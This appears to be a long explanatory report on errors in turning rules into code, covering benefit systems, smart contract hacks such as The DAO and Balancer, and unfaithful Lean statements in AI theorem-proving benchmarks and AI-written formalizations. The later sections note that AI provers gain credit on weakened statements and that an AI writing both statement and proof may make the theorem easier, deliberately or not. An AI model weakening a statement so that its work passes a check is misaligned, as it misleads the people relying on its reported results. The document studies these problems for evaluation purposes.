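Tests before launch did not stop the error in any of these cases. Such tests need not be elaborate to reveal serious problems. Citron cites a 2007 audit that ran six food stamp test cases through TIERS, the Texas benefits system, and found that it decided four of them wrongly, though six cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

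Claimants can find an error only if they can see its effect. Johnson's payments rose and fell although her job had not changed. A family that loses its Medicaid cover after failing to return a form is more likely to blame itself, because it doesn't know that the state should not have sent a form about the children. People who gain from an error have little reason to report it. The Colorado students who received food stamps without working enough hours were probably not the ones who complained.

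A person who finds an error may not be able to correct it for others. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while Robodebt was running, but the government kept using it. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important first-instance decisions on social security, so that one person's successful appeal can help the next. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy, recalls warning about averaging in 2017 and thinking that "they can't possibly have done that", but the scheme ran for about two more years.

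### Why these cases give no error rate

Public cases alone can't show how common translation errors are in government systems, because inquiries don't cover programs that work or errors that nobody has discovered. Among 1,000 programs, for example, 50 cases would become public if 10% of the programs contained a serious translation error and people discovered half of them, but also if 50% contained one and people discovered a tenth.

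The cases that become public tend to involve large sums, many people and losses that the victims notice, so they are not typical. Citron calls CBMS a worst case but suggests that less dramatic errors may be more dangerous, because people may not catch and fix them.

Even within one system, the number of known errors depends on how hard people have looked for them. Colorado's count of 900 wrong rules includes only those its programmers corrected, and the state searched for errors because of lawsuits and bad publicity. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many rules the system contained and how many wrong ones remained.

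Counts of affected people have a similar weakness, because they often combine cases with different causes. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that Australia's government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation. The suspensions are evidence of translation error only if incorrect code caused them, rather than an unlawful policy or an official's mistake.

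Measuring the rate of translation errors would require a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody has complained about. Someone who had not seen the program would have to work out each result from the law, compare it with the system's result, and trace every difference to the code, the data or the policy.

Outsiders cannot check a program's rules against the law without access to the program. The Royal Commission recommended that government agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that Australia consider giving a public body the power to audit them. Newer systems may make such audits harder. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a US state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. If the system has no written list of those rules, an auditor can still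 test its decisions, but cannot compare its rules with the statute one by one, as Citron did with Colorado's corrections.

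## Smart contracts: stated promises, deployed code and losses

Anyone can read a smart contract on a public blockchain, whereas outsiders can rarely read the software used to decide benefits. Researchers can therefore compare stated promises with code across a whole market, without waiting for someone to report a loss.

### Promises and code in fifty token sales

In a token sale, or initial coin offering, a company raises money by selling digital tokens, usually for use on a network it plans to build. Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (*Coin-Operated Capitalism*, 2019) studied the 50 largest sales of 2017, which raised about $2.6 billion. They read the marketing documents and sale agreements and looked for code that matched them. They were able to audit the code of 45 tokens.

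| Promise | Companies that made it | Companies without matching code |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the number of tokens | 40 | 11 |
| Destroying ("burning") some tokens | 19 | 7 |
| Vesting | 36 | 25 |

Vesting means founders get their tokens gradually, so they cannot sell everything at once and leave. Cohney and colleagues also looked for code that lets insiders change how a token works after people have bought it. They found such code in 12 contracts, and 8 of the 12 companies had not disclosed it. Only 14 of the 49 sales they could score had no mismatch of any kind between promise and code.

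These figures measure the gap between promises and code, but a gap is not necessarily a bad translation, because a company may never have meant to encode the promise. Cohney and colleagues caution that companies without a coded supply limit may never have promised to put one in code. A founder can also honour a vesting schedule by not selling, and a company can burn tokens by sending them to an address that nobody controls. The counts combine these cases with those of founders who did advertise "time-locked smart contracts" for their own tokens, for whom missing code would be a broken promise.

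Bernardi, Dor and colleagues (2020), in *WIP*, met the same ambiguity when they tested 24 types of token for a limit on supply. Most of the researchers worked at Certora, which makes the smart contract verifier they used. The verifier reported that eight of the 24 types broke the rule. In six of these, the limit depended on assumptions about the world outside the blockchain, and in the other two it depended on a separate contract whose output could change.

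An undisclosed power to modify a token is harder to excuse, because somebody had to write the code for it. Polybius, which planned a digital bank, told buyers that its team could change the contracts if two-thirds of token holders' votes approved. The deployed code let the contract's owner propose an entirely new version, which took effect after three days for everyone who did not opt out. Even so, the function may have come with a template rather than being a deliberate choice, because the code for Polybius and some other modifiable tokens credited a company called Ambisafe.

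Buyers apparently did not check whether promised vesting was in the code, since tokens with coded vesting earned about the same returns as tokens whose makers had promised vesting without coding it. Of the five most popular English-language sites that rated token sales, only one published anything about code quality, and it gave little detail.

### Contracts checked against a written standard

Token standards allow a fairer test, because a programmer who presents a contract as following a standard has accepted its rules. On Ethereum these standards are called ERCs (Ethereum Request for Comments). ERC-20 covers interchangeable tokens, ERC-721 unique ones, and ERC-1155 contracts that manage both. Each mixes function declarations with rules in English. Under ERC-20, for example, a transfer of zero tokens must work like any other transfer. An owner can also give someone else an allowance to spend,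 and the contract must check that it covers the amount before transferring the owner's tokens.

In *AuditGPT*, Xia, Shao and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare contracts with the standards, then reviewed every reported violation by hand. They confirmed 279 violations in 200 randomly selected contracts. Their reported total of 418 includes another 139 from 30 contracts they chose because each contained violations, so only the 279 is evidence of how common violations are.

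*SymGPT* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, used a model to translate the rules into a small formal language. A conventional program then searched for inputs that would make a contract break the rules. In 4,000 randomly chosen contracts, it found 5,783 violations and raised 122 false alarms. Of the violations, 1,375 gave a thief a clear way to take tokens or caused a similarly serious loss.

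Three patterns make up 96% of those violations. In 3,611 cases the contract rejects transfers of zero tokens, and in 672 it lacks the declaration of a required log entry. The third pattern, with 1,266 cases, is much more dangerous. The contract checks whether an allowance equals the largest number the system can store, rather than whether it covers the amount, and doesn't reduce the allowance after a transfer. Xia and colleagues call this a backdoor because it lets one address take any amount from another. It is unlikely that 1,266 programmers independently misread the standard this way. Copying is a better explanation, and some of the people who copied the code may have intended to steal.

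The backdoor pattern also explains why the two studies seem to disagree about serious violations. *AuditGPT* found 4 in 200 contracts, or 2 per 100, while *SymGPT* found 34 per 100. Without the backdoor, the *SymGPT* figure falls to 2.7 per 100. A rate of about 2 or 3 per 100 therefore better reflects how often programmers make a serious mistake of their own, though leaving out the tokens with the backdoor does not make the people who hold them any safer.

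Experts also misread the standards. Xia and colleagues compared their tool with a human auditing service on 32 contracts. The auditors found 68 violations, all of which the tool also found, and missed another 70. They also reported 12 violations that did not exist. Ten of these came from assuming that the ERC-20 rule to check the owner's balance in `transfer` also applied to `transferFrom`. The comparison favours the tool somewhat, because its makers decided which violations were real.

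The formal translation helped the tool mainly by preventing false alarms. On a set of 40 contracts with 159 known violations, GPT-5 found 152 when it compared the English rules directly with the code, but it also reported 266 that did not exist. The full tool found 157 and raised one false alarm. Three rules were too vague for the model to translate. The ERC-1155 technical standard, for instance, requires a transfer to stop on any error but does not list the possible errors.

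### The DAO: payment before bookkeeping

The best-known early case of a mismatch between stated promises and deployed code leading to a loss is The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a smart contract. In spring 2016 investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million, and were supposed to vote on which projects to fund. A member who disagreed could leave and take out a share of the ether.

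The intended rule was that a departing member receives that share once. In simplified Python, the contract did this:

```
def leave(member):
    pay(member, balance[member])
    balance[member] = 0
```

This works if the member is a person with an ordinary account. But on Ethereum a member can also be another smart contract, and paying a contract can run its code before the next line here runs. If that code calls `leave` again, the recorded balance has not yet changed. A member with 10 ether who makes three such requests, each before the previous one finishes, receives 30 ether. Recording the amount and setting the balance to zero before paying solves the problem, because a repeated request then yields nothing.

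On 17 June 2016, someone used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, out of the fund. Programmers had publicly described the general problem days earlier, and on 12 June one of The DAO's creators had announced that its money was not at risk. The fund's balance was public, so observers noticed the theft while it was happening.

The DAO's published terms gave the code precedence over any description of it in words, so it is unclear whether the code was unfaithful to anything. If the code is the rule, it cannot differ from the rule, and the person who took the ether was entitled to it. Most Ethereum users did not accept this, and evidently thought that The DAO had an intended rule apart from its code. The fund's own rules locked the stolen ether for several weeks, and in July users adopted a change to the blockchain that returned it to the investors. A minority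 refused the change and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

### Compound: a missing equals sign

Compound is a system for lending and borrowing tokens. It rewards users in some of its markets with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the system. One such change, Proposal 62, took effect at the end of September 2021 and was meant to let the system reward lenders and borrowers at different rates.

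Compound keeps an index for each market, which rises as rewards build up, and records for each user the index at the last payment. The user is owed the deposit multiplied by the difference. All indexes should begin at the same starting value, but some existing users had a 0 on record, so the new code had to replace the 0 with the starting value. In simplified form:

```
if user_index == 0 and market_index > START:
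    user_index = START
reward = deposit * (market_index - user_index)
```

Suppose the starting value is 1,000 and a user has deposited 5 tokens. In a market whose index has risen to 1,002, the program replaces the user's 0 with 1,000, and the reward is 5 × 2 = 10. In a market that has never paid rewards, the index is still 1,000, which is not greater than the starting value, so the program keeps the 0 and the reward is 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 instead of 0. Using `>=` instead of `>` would have prevented this. The mistake is like reading "does not exceed" as "is less than" in a benefit rule, except that this one paid people too much.

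Users noticed within hours that they could claim enormous rewards. The error exposed about 280,000 COMP, worth around $80 million. Nobody could stop the payments for about a week, because any change needed a new vote and a waiting period. Before a correction took effect, somebody called a public function that moved roughly 200,000 more COMP into the contract making the payments. Some recipients returned their tokens, so the final loss was smaller than the amount at risk. Users' deposits were safe throughout.

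A test with a market that had never paid rewards and a user who had joined before the change would have revealed the error.

### Balancer: rounding in the wrong direction

Balancer lets people trade tokens with a pool instead of with each other. When a trader asks for an amount of one token, the contract calculates how much of another token the trader must pay. It works in whole numbers of very small units, so it must round fractions up or down. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the usual rule is to round in the pool's favour. The contract should therefore have rounded up the amount the trader takes before calculating the payment, but Balancer's code rounded it down.

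Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the auditing company OpenZeppelin, give the numbers from one of the attacker's transactions. The contract multiplied the amount by an exchange rate of about 1.058:

| Units taken | Exact result | Rounded down | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

The loss is always less than one unit. For most tokens a unit is a tiny fraction of a cent, so the error hardly matters in a trade of normal size. In a trade of 17 units, however, the contract undercharges by several percent. On 3 November 2025 an attacker temporarily reduced several pools to tiny balances and made many of these undercharged trades.

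Balancer's programmers had acknowledged in a code comment that the right rounding direction depends on the token, but they called the expected impact "minimal". In an early version of the comment, they added that no error would occur unless somebody replaced the function that supplies the multiplier. At that time the multipliers only adjusted for the number of decimal places, so they left no fraction to drop. In July 2021 the programmers replaced the function for a new type of pool so that the multiplier included exchange rates, and in September they did the same for the type that the attacker later emptied. These changes made the comment's assumption false, much as a benefits program becomes wrong when the law changes and nobody updates the program.

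Estimates of the loss from the Balancer hack vary with what they include. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* puts it at more than $100 million across nine blockchain networks. Bloomberg Law's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) cites an estimate of about $128 million from the security firm Cyvers. Brener and colleagues put the total above $120 million, including losses from copies of Balancer's code.

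In October 2021 the security company Trail of Bits reviewed a different type of Balancer pool from the one later attacked, and reported a rounding problem in the way the pool used a shared library of calculations. The auditors could not establish whether anyone could profit from the problem, so they marked it "undetermined severity" and recommended automated tests of every rounding direction. In September 2022 they reviewed the type of pool that was later attacked, but that review explicitly excluded the shared library. Trail of Bits now says that the attacker used the same vulnerability it had reported in 2021.

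OpenZeppelin's two audits did not cover the new pools either. The second began in August 2021 and ended on 10 September, ten days before the programmers added the pool type that the attacker later emptied. Four companies had reviewed Balancer's code, each with a different scope. These accounts all come from companies defending their own work, but they agree on the cause. Once the attack had begun, Certora identified the flaw in less than three hours, although it had been in the code for four years.

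### What the verifier had proved about Balancer

Certora had also reviewed the pools in 2022, partly with its verifier. People who put tokens into a pool receive shares in it, and Certora confirms that it proved two properties of these shares:

- The shares in all users' accounts never add up to more than the recorded total.
- Nobody can create new shares unless the pool's assets increase.

Both properties are sensible, but neither restricts what happens in a trade. Suppose a pool has 100 shares and holds 100 coins. A trader arrives with 50 coins, swaps them for another token, swaps back, and leaves with 60 because of rounding errors. The pool now holds 90 coins, so each share has fallen in value from 1 coin to 0.90. Both properties still hold, because the shares add up correctly and nobody has created a new one.

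After the attack, Certora named two further properties that would have exposed the flaw, both of which the example violates. One is that swapping one token for another and back never leaves a trader with more than they started with. The other is that no user's action reduces the value of a share.

These properties are easier to think of once one knows what went wrong, and checking the right property might still have missed the flaw. Certora made the 2022 proofs manageable by replacing the pool's calculations with simplified versions, which it acknowledges can hide small rounding errors. A proof about the simplified pool might have succeeded while the real pool lost money. For Balancer's next version, Certora did check that swapping back and forth brings no gain, but again only for simplified pools, because the full calculations were too complex for the verifier. It added tests where it could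 not complete a proof.

Trail of Bits argues that the rule "rounding must favor the protocol" is too weak, because small errors can combine over several operations. Balancer's code did not meet even this rule.

### Wrong properties and missing ones

A specification can fail because a property's formal content differs from what its author intended, or because a property is missing. These two failures need different checks.

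A missing property is harder to notice than a wrong one. Suppose someone writing Certora's property about swapping back and forth had reversed the comparison, so that a trader must never end up with *less* than at the start. A correct pool would violate this because pools charge fees, and the verifier would report a failure that leads the author to the mistake. If the property had instead allowed traders to end up with up to twice as much, the proof might succeed, but a careful reader could still see that the limit is too generous. Someone who read Balancer's two proved properties would have found no mistake in either. To notice what was missing, they would have had to think of what else ought to be true of a pool, which takes knowledge of how pools can lose money. Some tools can help by altering a program or specification and checking whether any proof then fails.

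This matters for the argument that a person need only read the short formal statement, because reading can establish that each property is right but not that the properties together are sufficient.

Checks inside contracts can also be either wrong or missing. In May 2025 the exchange Cetus lost around $220 million because a check for numbers too large for a calculation used the wrong limit. The programmers had anticipated the danger, but their rule against it was wrong, as in Compound's case. In March 2023 the lending system Euler Finance lost about $197 million because a rule was missing. *LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Euler had a function that let users give away some of their tokens. The function checked that users had the tokens but not that they could still cover their debts afterwards.

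Gao and colleagues' tool looks for missing rules by collecting the checks that established contracts make before similar actions, then searching for contracts that leave one out. For example, another lending contract checks a user's debts before letting the user withdraw tokens, which suggests that Euler should have checked them too. The tool detected 94.3% of the vulnerable cases in one collection of past attacks. It depends on other programmers having thought of the rule, so it should work better for common functions than for new ones.

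Bernardi and colleagues likewise propose reusing properties across projects, because in their experience stating what a contract must satisfy is the hardest part of verification, harder than the proof. Their example is a test release of MakerDAO, a system that issues a digital currency. It held auctions in which bidders competed to accept the smallest prize for a fixed payment. The prize started at the largest number the system could store, so a sole bidder could win almost that many newly created tokens. The general property that a token's supply must have a limit was enough to expose the flaw, although that property was not written with auctions in mind. Human auditors and outside bug hunters also found the flaw independently.

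Professional audits suggest that faulty intentions are rare compared with faulty or missing checks. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) classified 246 findings from 23 audits by Trail of Bits. Only three were cases where the program did what its developers intended but the intention was mistaken. Inadequate input checking was the largest category, at 36%. Groce and colleagues estimate that automated tests of custom properties could have detected 17 of the 27 findings that were both severe and easy to exploit. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that somebody would have thought of the right property and written it correctly.

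The programmers' own tests seem to have made little difference to the number of findings. Projects with extensive tests had 11.1 findings on average, and those with weak tests had 11. Only three projects had weak tests, and the extensively tested ones may have been more complex, so the comparison is rough. But one would expect this result if programmers overlook the same things when writing tests as when writing code, like encoders who write their own answer keys.

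*GPTScan*, which presents another tool for finding such flaws, cites a study in which existing tools could not detect about 80% of security bugs in blockchain software, because nobody had given the tools a description of what the particular software should do. That figure applies to the tools available at the time, but a better tool would still need such a description.

### How much money is lost because of faulty rules

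Many thefts from blockchains have nothing to do with bad specifications, so the sums above do not show that bad specifications cause most thefts. If a thief steals the secret key that controls an account, the contract correctly carries out the thief's instructions. Trail of Bits attributes the biggest thefts of 2021 to stolen keys, compromised websites and faulty access controls.

*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) puts total losses for 2025 at $2.51 billion, which allows a rough estimate of the share caused by faulty contract rules. The largest theft was from the exchange Bybit, which lost about $1.5 billion after attackers tampered with the software its staff used to approve transfers. If the total includes this theft, it accounts for about 60% of the losses, leaving at most 40% for faulty contract rules. Contract failures at Cetus and Balancer together caused around $340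 million in losses, or 14%. The remaining losses include both smaller contract failures and stolen keys, so the true share is probably between 14% and 40%.

One year's result is weak evidence about the next year's. Francis reports losses of $8.74 billion for 2026 by the start of November, more than three times the total for 2025. One theft on the scale of Bybit's can raise or lower the shares by many percentage points.

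Counting incidents gives a different result from counting money, because most incidents are small. For the third quarter of 2026, EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reports one count of 268 incidents with losses of $1.28 billion and another of 107 incidents with losses of $1.18 billion. The longer list has two and a half times as many incidents but only about 8% more in losses. If the additional incidents were mostly small contract failures, faulty rules would account for a much larger share of incidents on the longer list than on the shorter one, but almost the same share of losses.

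Gao and colleagues cite studies finding that the most costly attacks exploit missing or wrongly enforced business rules. The comparison is with other flaws in code, such as numbers that exceed their maximum size, and not with stolen keys, so it does not contradict the Bybit figure.

Even among flaws in code, the share that involves a missing property depends on how researchers classify them. The DAO's flaw follows a well-known pattern, reentrancy, in which a contract calls outside code before it finishes updating its own records. A tool can recognize this pattern without knowing what the contract is for, so many studies count it as an ordinary programming bug. But the contract also violated the rule that members receive their share once, and nobody had written that rule as a property to check. On a broad definition, almost every theft through a contract flaw involves a missing property, since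 the owners would have agreed to a rule against it if asked. A narrower definition counts only flaws that no general-purpose tool could recognize, which excludes The DAO.

Faulty configuration is also hard to separate from faulty code. Groce and colleagues use the term for cases in which a correct contract is given bad settings, such as unsuitable prices, and these made up only 2% of their findings. But a contract could also reject unsuitable prices, so one auditor might report a bad setting where another reports a missing check. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to stolen keys. Trail of Bits recommends limiting how fast money can leave a contract, which would reduce the damage from a stolen key or an unknown flaw.

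## Audits of formal statements in mathematics

Mathematicians seldom disagree about what a published theorem means, so a reader who compares a formal statement with its source can usually tell a mistranslation from a defensible reading. This is harder with smart contracts, because auditors often have to guess what the owners intended.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of the same name, which states mathematical problems in Lean. It reports that contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. In 252 of these cases (87%), the source was accurate and explicit, and whoever formalized it made the mistake. In the other 39, the source was incomplete or wrong. Witt's team, by contrast, did not try to count errors in the encodings of Australian copyright law.

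### Competition problems and textbook theorems

Developers of AI theorem provers test them on problems that people have translated into Lean. One collection, miniF2F, contains 488 problems, many from school competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another, ProofNet, contains 371 theorems from undergraduate textbooks. A prover gets credit when Lean accepts its proof of the formal statement, even if that statement doesn't match the English one.

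*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared the English and Lean versions of every miniF2F problem, found discrepancies in more than half, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. The proportion with discrepancies overstates the rate of mistranslation, because it includes problems whose English version was at fault and others whose Lean version was flawed only in giving away the answer.

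Ospanov and colleagues found that 16 Lean statements were impossible to prove. Another 169 were easier than the original problems because they left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or covered only some of the numbers in question. They call 81 of these "excessively simplified", meaning that the goal had changed significantly.

A formal statement may simplify the original problem only slightly. One problem is to find x when √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) = 9, and the answer is 72. The Lean version required only a proof that 9 = √(x + 9). The omitted step, squaring both sides to get x = 72, is one line of school algebra, but a prover could get full credit without producing the answer.

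In *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), experts judged whether formal statements captured the problems and found errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports a similar figure for ProofNet, with mistakes in 118 of 371 entries (32%). It describes three passes through the collection. Each pass involved reading every statement, running a theorem prover and examining its proofs for signs that it had exploited a flaw, and searching by computer for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. The version checked had been converted to Lean 4, so some of the mistakes may come from the conversion.

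Textbook theorems seem to be harder to formalize correctly than competition problems, probably because they use more advanced concepts, each of which needs a correct formal definition. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, expects relatively few misstatements among them because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

### Errors in a reviewed collection

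Formal Conjectures has stricter checks than these older collections. It contains 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and maintainers of Mathlib helped audit the first set before its release in May 2025. DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand but now mostly use AI tools.

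The 291 corrections fall into six types:

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source, such as by omitting a condition | 140 | 48% |
| Overlooking how Lean treats numbers and other objects | 103 | 35% |
| Missing a convention that the source left unstated | 23 | 8% |
| Copying a problem that had changed through repetition | 15 | 5% |
| Misplacing brackets or similar symbols | 9 | 3% |
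| Copying a mathematical mistake in the source | 1 | 0.3% |

An audit of 100 statements drawn at random from an earlier release found 14 unfaithful ones, which *Formal Conjectures* treats as a minimum. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, four were unprovable, and three were too weak. The audit gives a better estimate of the error rate than dividing 291 by 7,559, which gives about 4%, because the 291 are only the errors that somebody found and fixed.

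With a sample of 100, the true error rate could be between about 8% and 22%, even if the auditors missed nothing. The sample contained no open problems, and 43 of the statements were simple checks or basic facts about definitions. If these are easier to get right, the error rate among research results is higher than 14%.

| Collection | Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | Unprovable statements | 3% |
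| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | Statements easier than the problem | 35% |
| miniF2F | Chen and colleagues | Errors in meaning | 16% |
| ProofNet | Chen and colleagues | Errors in meaning | 39% |
| ProofNet | *Reliable Evaluation* | Mistakes of any kind | 32% |
| Formal Conjectures | *Formal Conjectures* | Unfaithful statements in a sample | At least 14% |

The results in the miniF2F rows depend heavily on what counts as an error. For example, someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true may not mind that the Lean version reveals the answer, but a competition judge would.

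### Misstatements in words and symbols

A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The problem is to determine whether at least one sum of a member of each set must be composite (a product of smaller whole numbers, such as 15). Green left it implicit that N is large, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N is 1, both sets contain only 1, so the only sum is 2, which is prime. The answer to the Lean version was therefore trivially no, while Green's problem remained open.

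Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The rule (a − b) + b = a is then false, because (3 − 5) + 5 is 5, not 3. The convention can also make a statement too easy to prove. For example, "a − b is never negative" is true for all natural numbers a and b in Lean.

Roots cause similar trouble. One miniF2F problem states that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Under the definition taught in school, the cube root of −8 is −2, so a negative r would make the left side of the first equation negative, and only a positive r can satisfy it. Mathlib's power function, which is designed to be compatible with complex numbers, gives 1 as the cube root of −8. As a result, an r of about −143.6 also satisfies the first equation, but r³ + 1/r³ is then about −2.96 million. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that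 the statement fails for a negative r.

An error in a definition can affect every statement that uses it. A contributor to Formal Conjectures defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every i. In Lean, a polynomial's coefficients above its degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial met this definition, not even x² + x + 1. Any theorem about all such polynomials would therefore have been vacuously true, and any claim that one exists would have been false. The corrected definition considers only coefficients up to the polynomial's degree.

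The first Lean version of Erdős Problem 728 was a faithful translation, but the source statement made the problem too easy. The problem was to determine whether, for all positive ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that a and b are both greater than εn, a + b is greater than n + C log n, and a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. When ε is less than 1, one can set a equal to n. Both products are then n!·b!, and any sufficiently large b meets the other conditions. The intended problem also required a + b to be only slightly larger than n, which rules out this solution.

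### False statements and weak statements

An attempt to prove a false statement usually exposes the error, as with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zero, because no proof exists. Proving a statement that is weaker than the intended theorem does not expose the error, because any proof of the intended theorem also proves the weaker statement. A shorter proof that avoids the difficult part may also work.

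Ospanov and colleagues ran several theorem provers on the miniF2F problems before and after correcting them. The results for one, Goedel-V2, show how the two kinds of error affect a score:

| Fault in the original Lean statement | Problems | Proved before correction | Proved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| Simplified | 88 | 75 | 68 |
| Excessively simplified | 81 | 73 | 55 |

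Unprovable statements lowered the prover's score, which gives developers a reason to investigate them. Before this audit, the team behind another prover had fixed five miniF2F statements, all unprovable. Weak statements raised the score, and developers have less reason to check what a prover proved when it succeeds.

This protection against false statements is weaker for open problems, because provers are expected to fail on them. If the problem is a question, as Green's is, a disproof of a faulty version can be mistaken for the discovery that the answer is "no". People therefore inspect every result on an open problem in Formal Conjectures. When they examine AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs, they mainly find misstatements.

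A proof sometimes shows whether an error in the formal statement matters. Boris Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to prove the Formal Conjectures version of Erdős Problem 124, which contained an extra condition by mistake. An extra condition normally weakens a theorem, but Aristotle's proof never used this one, so the same proof works without it.

A successful proof can also be evidence that a formal statement is correct. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification. The theorem's formal statement depends on thousands of lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reports no known case of anyone claiming to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and describes the existence of the proof as by far the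 strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

This argument works against some errors but not others. If one sporadic group were defined wrongly, the list would probably omit a real group, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and Lean would accept no proof of it. But if a family were defined so loosely that it covered every finite simple group, the claim would be true and easy to prove. The length of Axiom's proof makes such a gross error unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a harmless extra entry on the list.

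### Lean code for part of a paper

An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can make the statement easier to prove, deliberately or not. One safeguard is to use a statement that somebody else wrote beforehand. OpenAI took the Lean statement of its Navier–Stokes theorem from Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as notation, though the accompanying English proof is the subject of a dispute. Lean proofs of pre-existing statements also confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, both announced in 2026.

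Most new results have no such statement written in advance. By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results in OpenAI's October release does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement but not the paper's headline result.

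These 38 cases (13%) are incomplete coverage, not mistranslation. OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers, not that it stated their main theorems. Xena's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished. The code for the Lech paper may well translate Corollary 5.4 faithfully. It would be a mistranslation if it presented a weaker theorem as Lech's conjecture.

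*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which concerns a result in quantum computing theory, distinguishes between missing and unfaithful statements in its audit procedure. A statement is "missing" if no Lean statement corresponds to the one in the paper. It is "unfaithful" if one exists but has additional assumptions, changed quantifiers (such as "there is" in place of "for every") or a weaker conclusion. Missing statements are easier to find, because an auditor can look for each of the paper's theorems in the code, while finding unfaithful ones requires understanding both versions. Both are equally misleading to someone who hears only that a paper "was checked in Lean".

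The 13% does not indicate how many of the other 250 or so statements are mistranslated. Xena reports no reason to expect them to differ from their papers, but notes that nobody has yet checked them systematically.

Individual cases show that AI systems write unfaithful statements. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, reports that GPT-5.6-Sol spent eight days formalizing almost all of it in Lean. On the second day, this work exposed gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But two days after the model finished, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that did not follow from those in the paper. Lean could not detect that these assumptions made the formal theorem too weak.

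*Paper2Lean* (2026) presents an AI system that formalized 20 research papers. In one example, a statement passed both the system's own check of meaning and Lean's check of the proof, although it omitted the claim it was supposed to express. Human reviewers found the omission. Neither this case nor the algebra paper gives an error rate, but in both, comparison with the source revealed mismatches in statements that Lean had accepted.

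### HumanLean and its nine papers

*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that a research group led by Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, audited AI-written mathematics from OpenAI and Axiom, along with 29 other AI-assisted proofs. The group found inconsistencies between papers and code across these sources. It then developed HumanLean, a system meant to prevent such errors and to produce formalizations that are easier to read, with assumptions and borrowed results set out.

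The group also formalized nine papers on various topics, and human reviewers found no mismatches in them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if 28% of the system's formalizations contained a mismatch, a set of nine would have none about one time in twenty.

Several of the reported inconsistencies are differences in proof method between the code and the paper, rather than errors in the statement of a theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Cole that mistakes in stating problems are serious but that differences in the argument matter less if the solution still holds. Cole also describes Xena's 38 cases as the same problem, although those papers came with code for a different or smaller result. Adding up these mismatches would therefore not give a rate of mistranslation.

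Vechev and de Moura also disagree about the remedy. Vechev argues that there are too few experts to check so much code, especially when it is hard to read, while de Moura questions whether another AI tool is the solution. A tool that makes statements easier to read would help the experts who check them, but it could also introduce errors.

### From theorems to laws and policies

The percentages themselves do not carry over to legal programs. More than a third of the corrections in Formal Conjectures (112 of 291) concern how Lean treats numbers, objects and symbols, and Python and the French tax authority's language M have different pitfalls. Many statements in Formal Conjectures also involve research mathematics, which is much harder to express than an income limit.

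The largest group of errors is more relevant because these errors can occur in any formal language. They include omitting a condition, confusing "and" with "or", and applying "for every" to the wrong part of a sentence. The Medicaid systems that tested whole households instead of individuals had an error of this kind. In Formal Conjectures, such errors occurred despite clear sources and expert review, so there is little reason to expect experts encoding a clear statute to avoid them without further checks.

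Legal programs also contain many rules, whereas the audits assess statements one at a time. If each rule independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 50-rule program would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Ambiguity in legal text would add disagreements that mostly don't arise in the mathematical audits.

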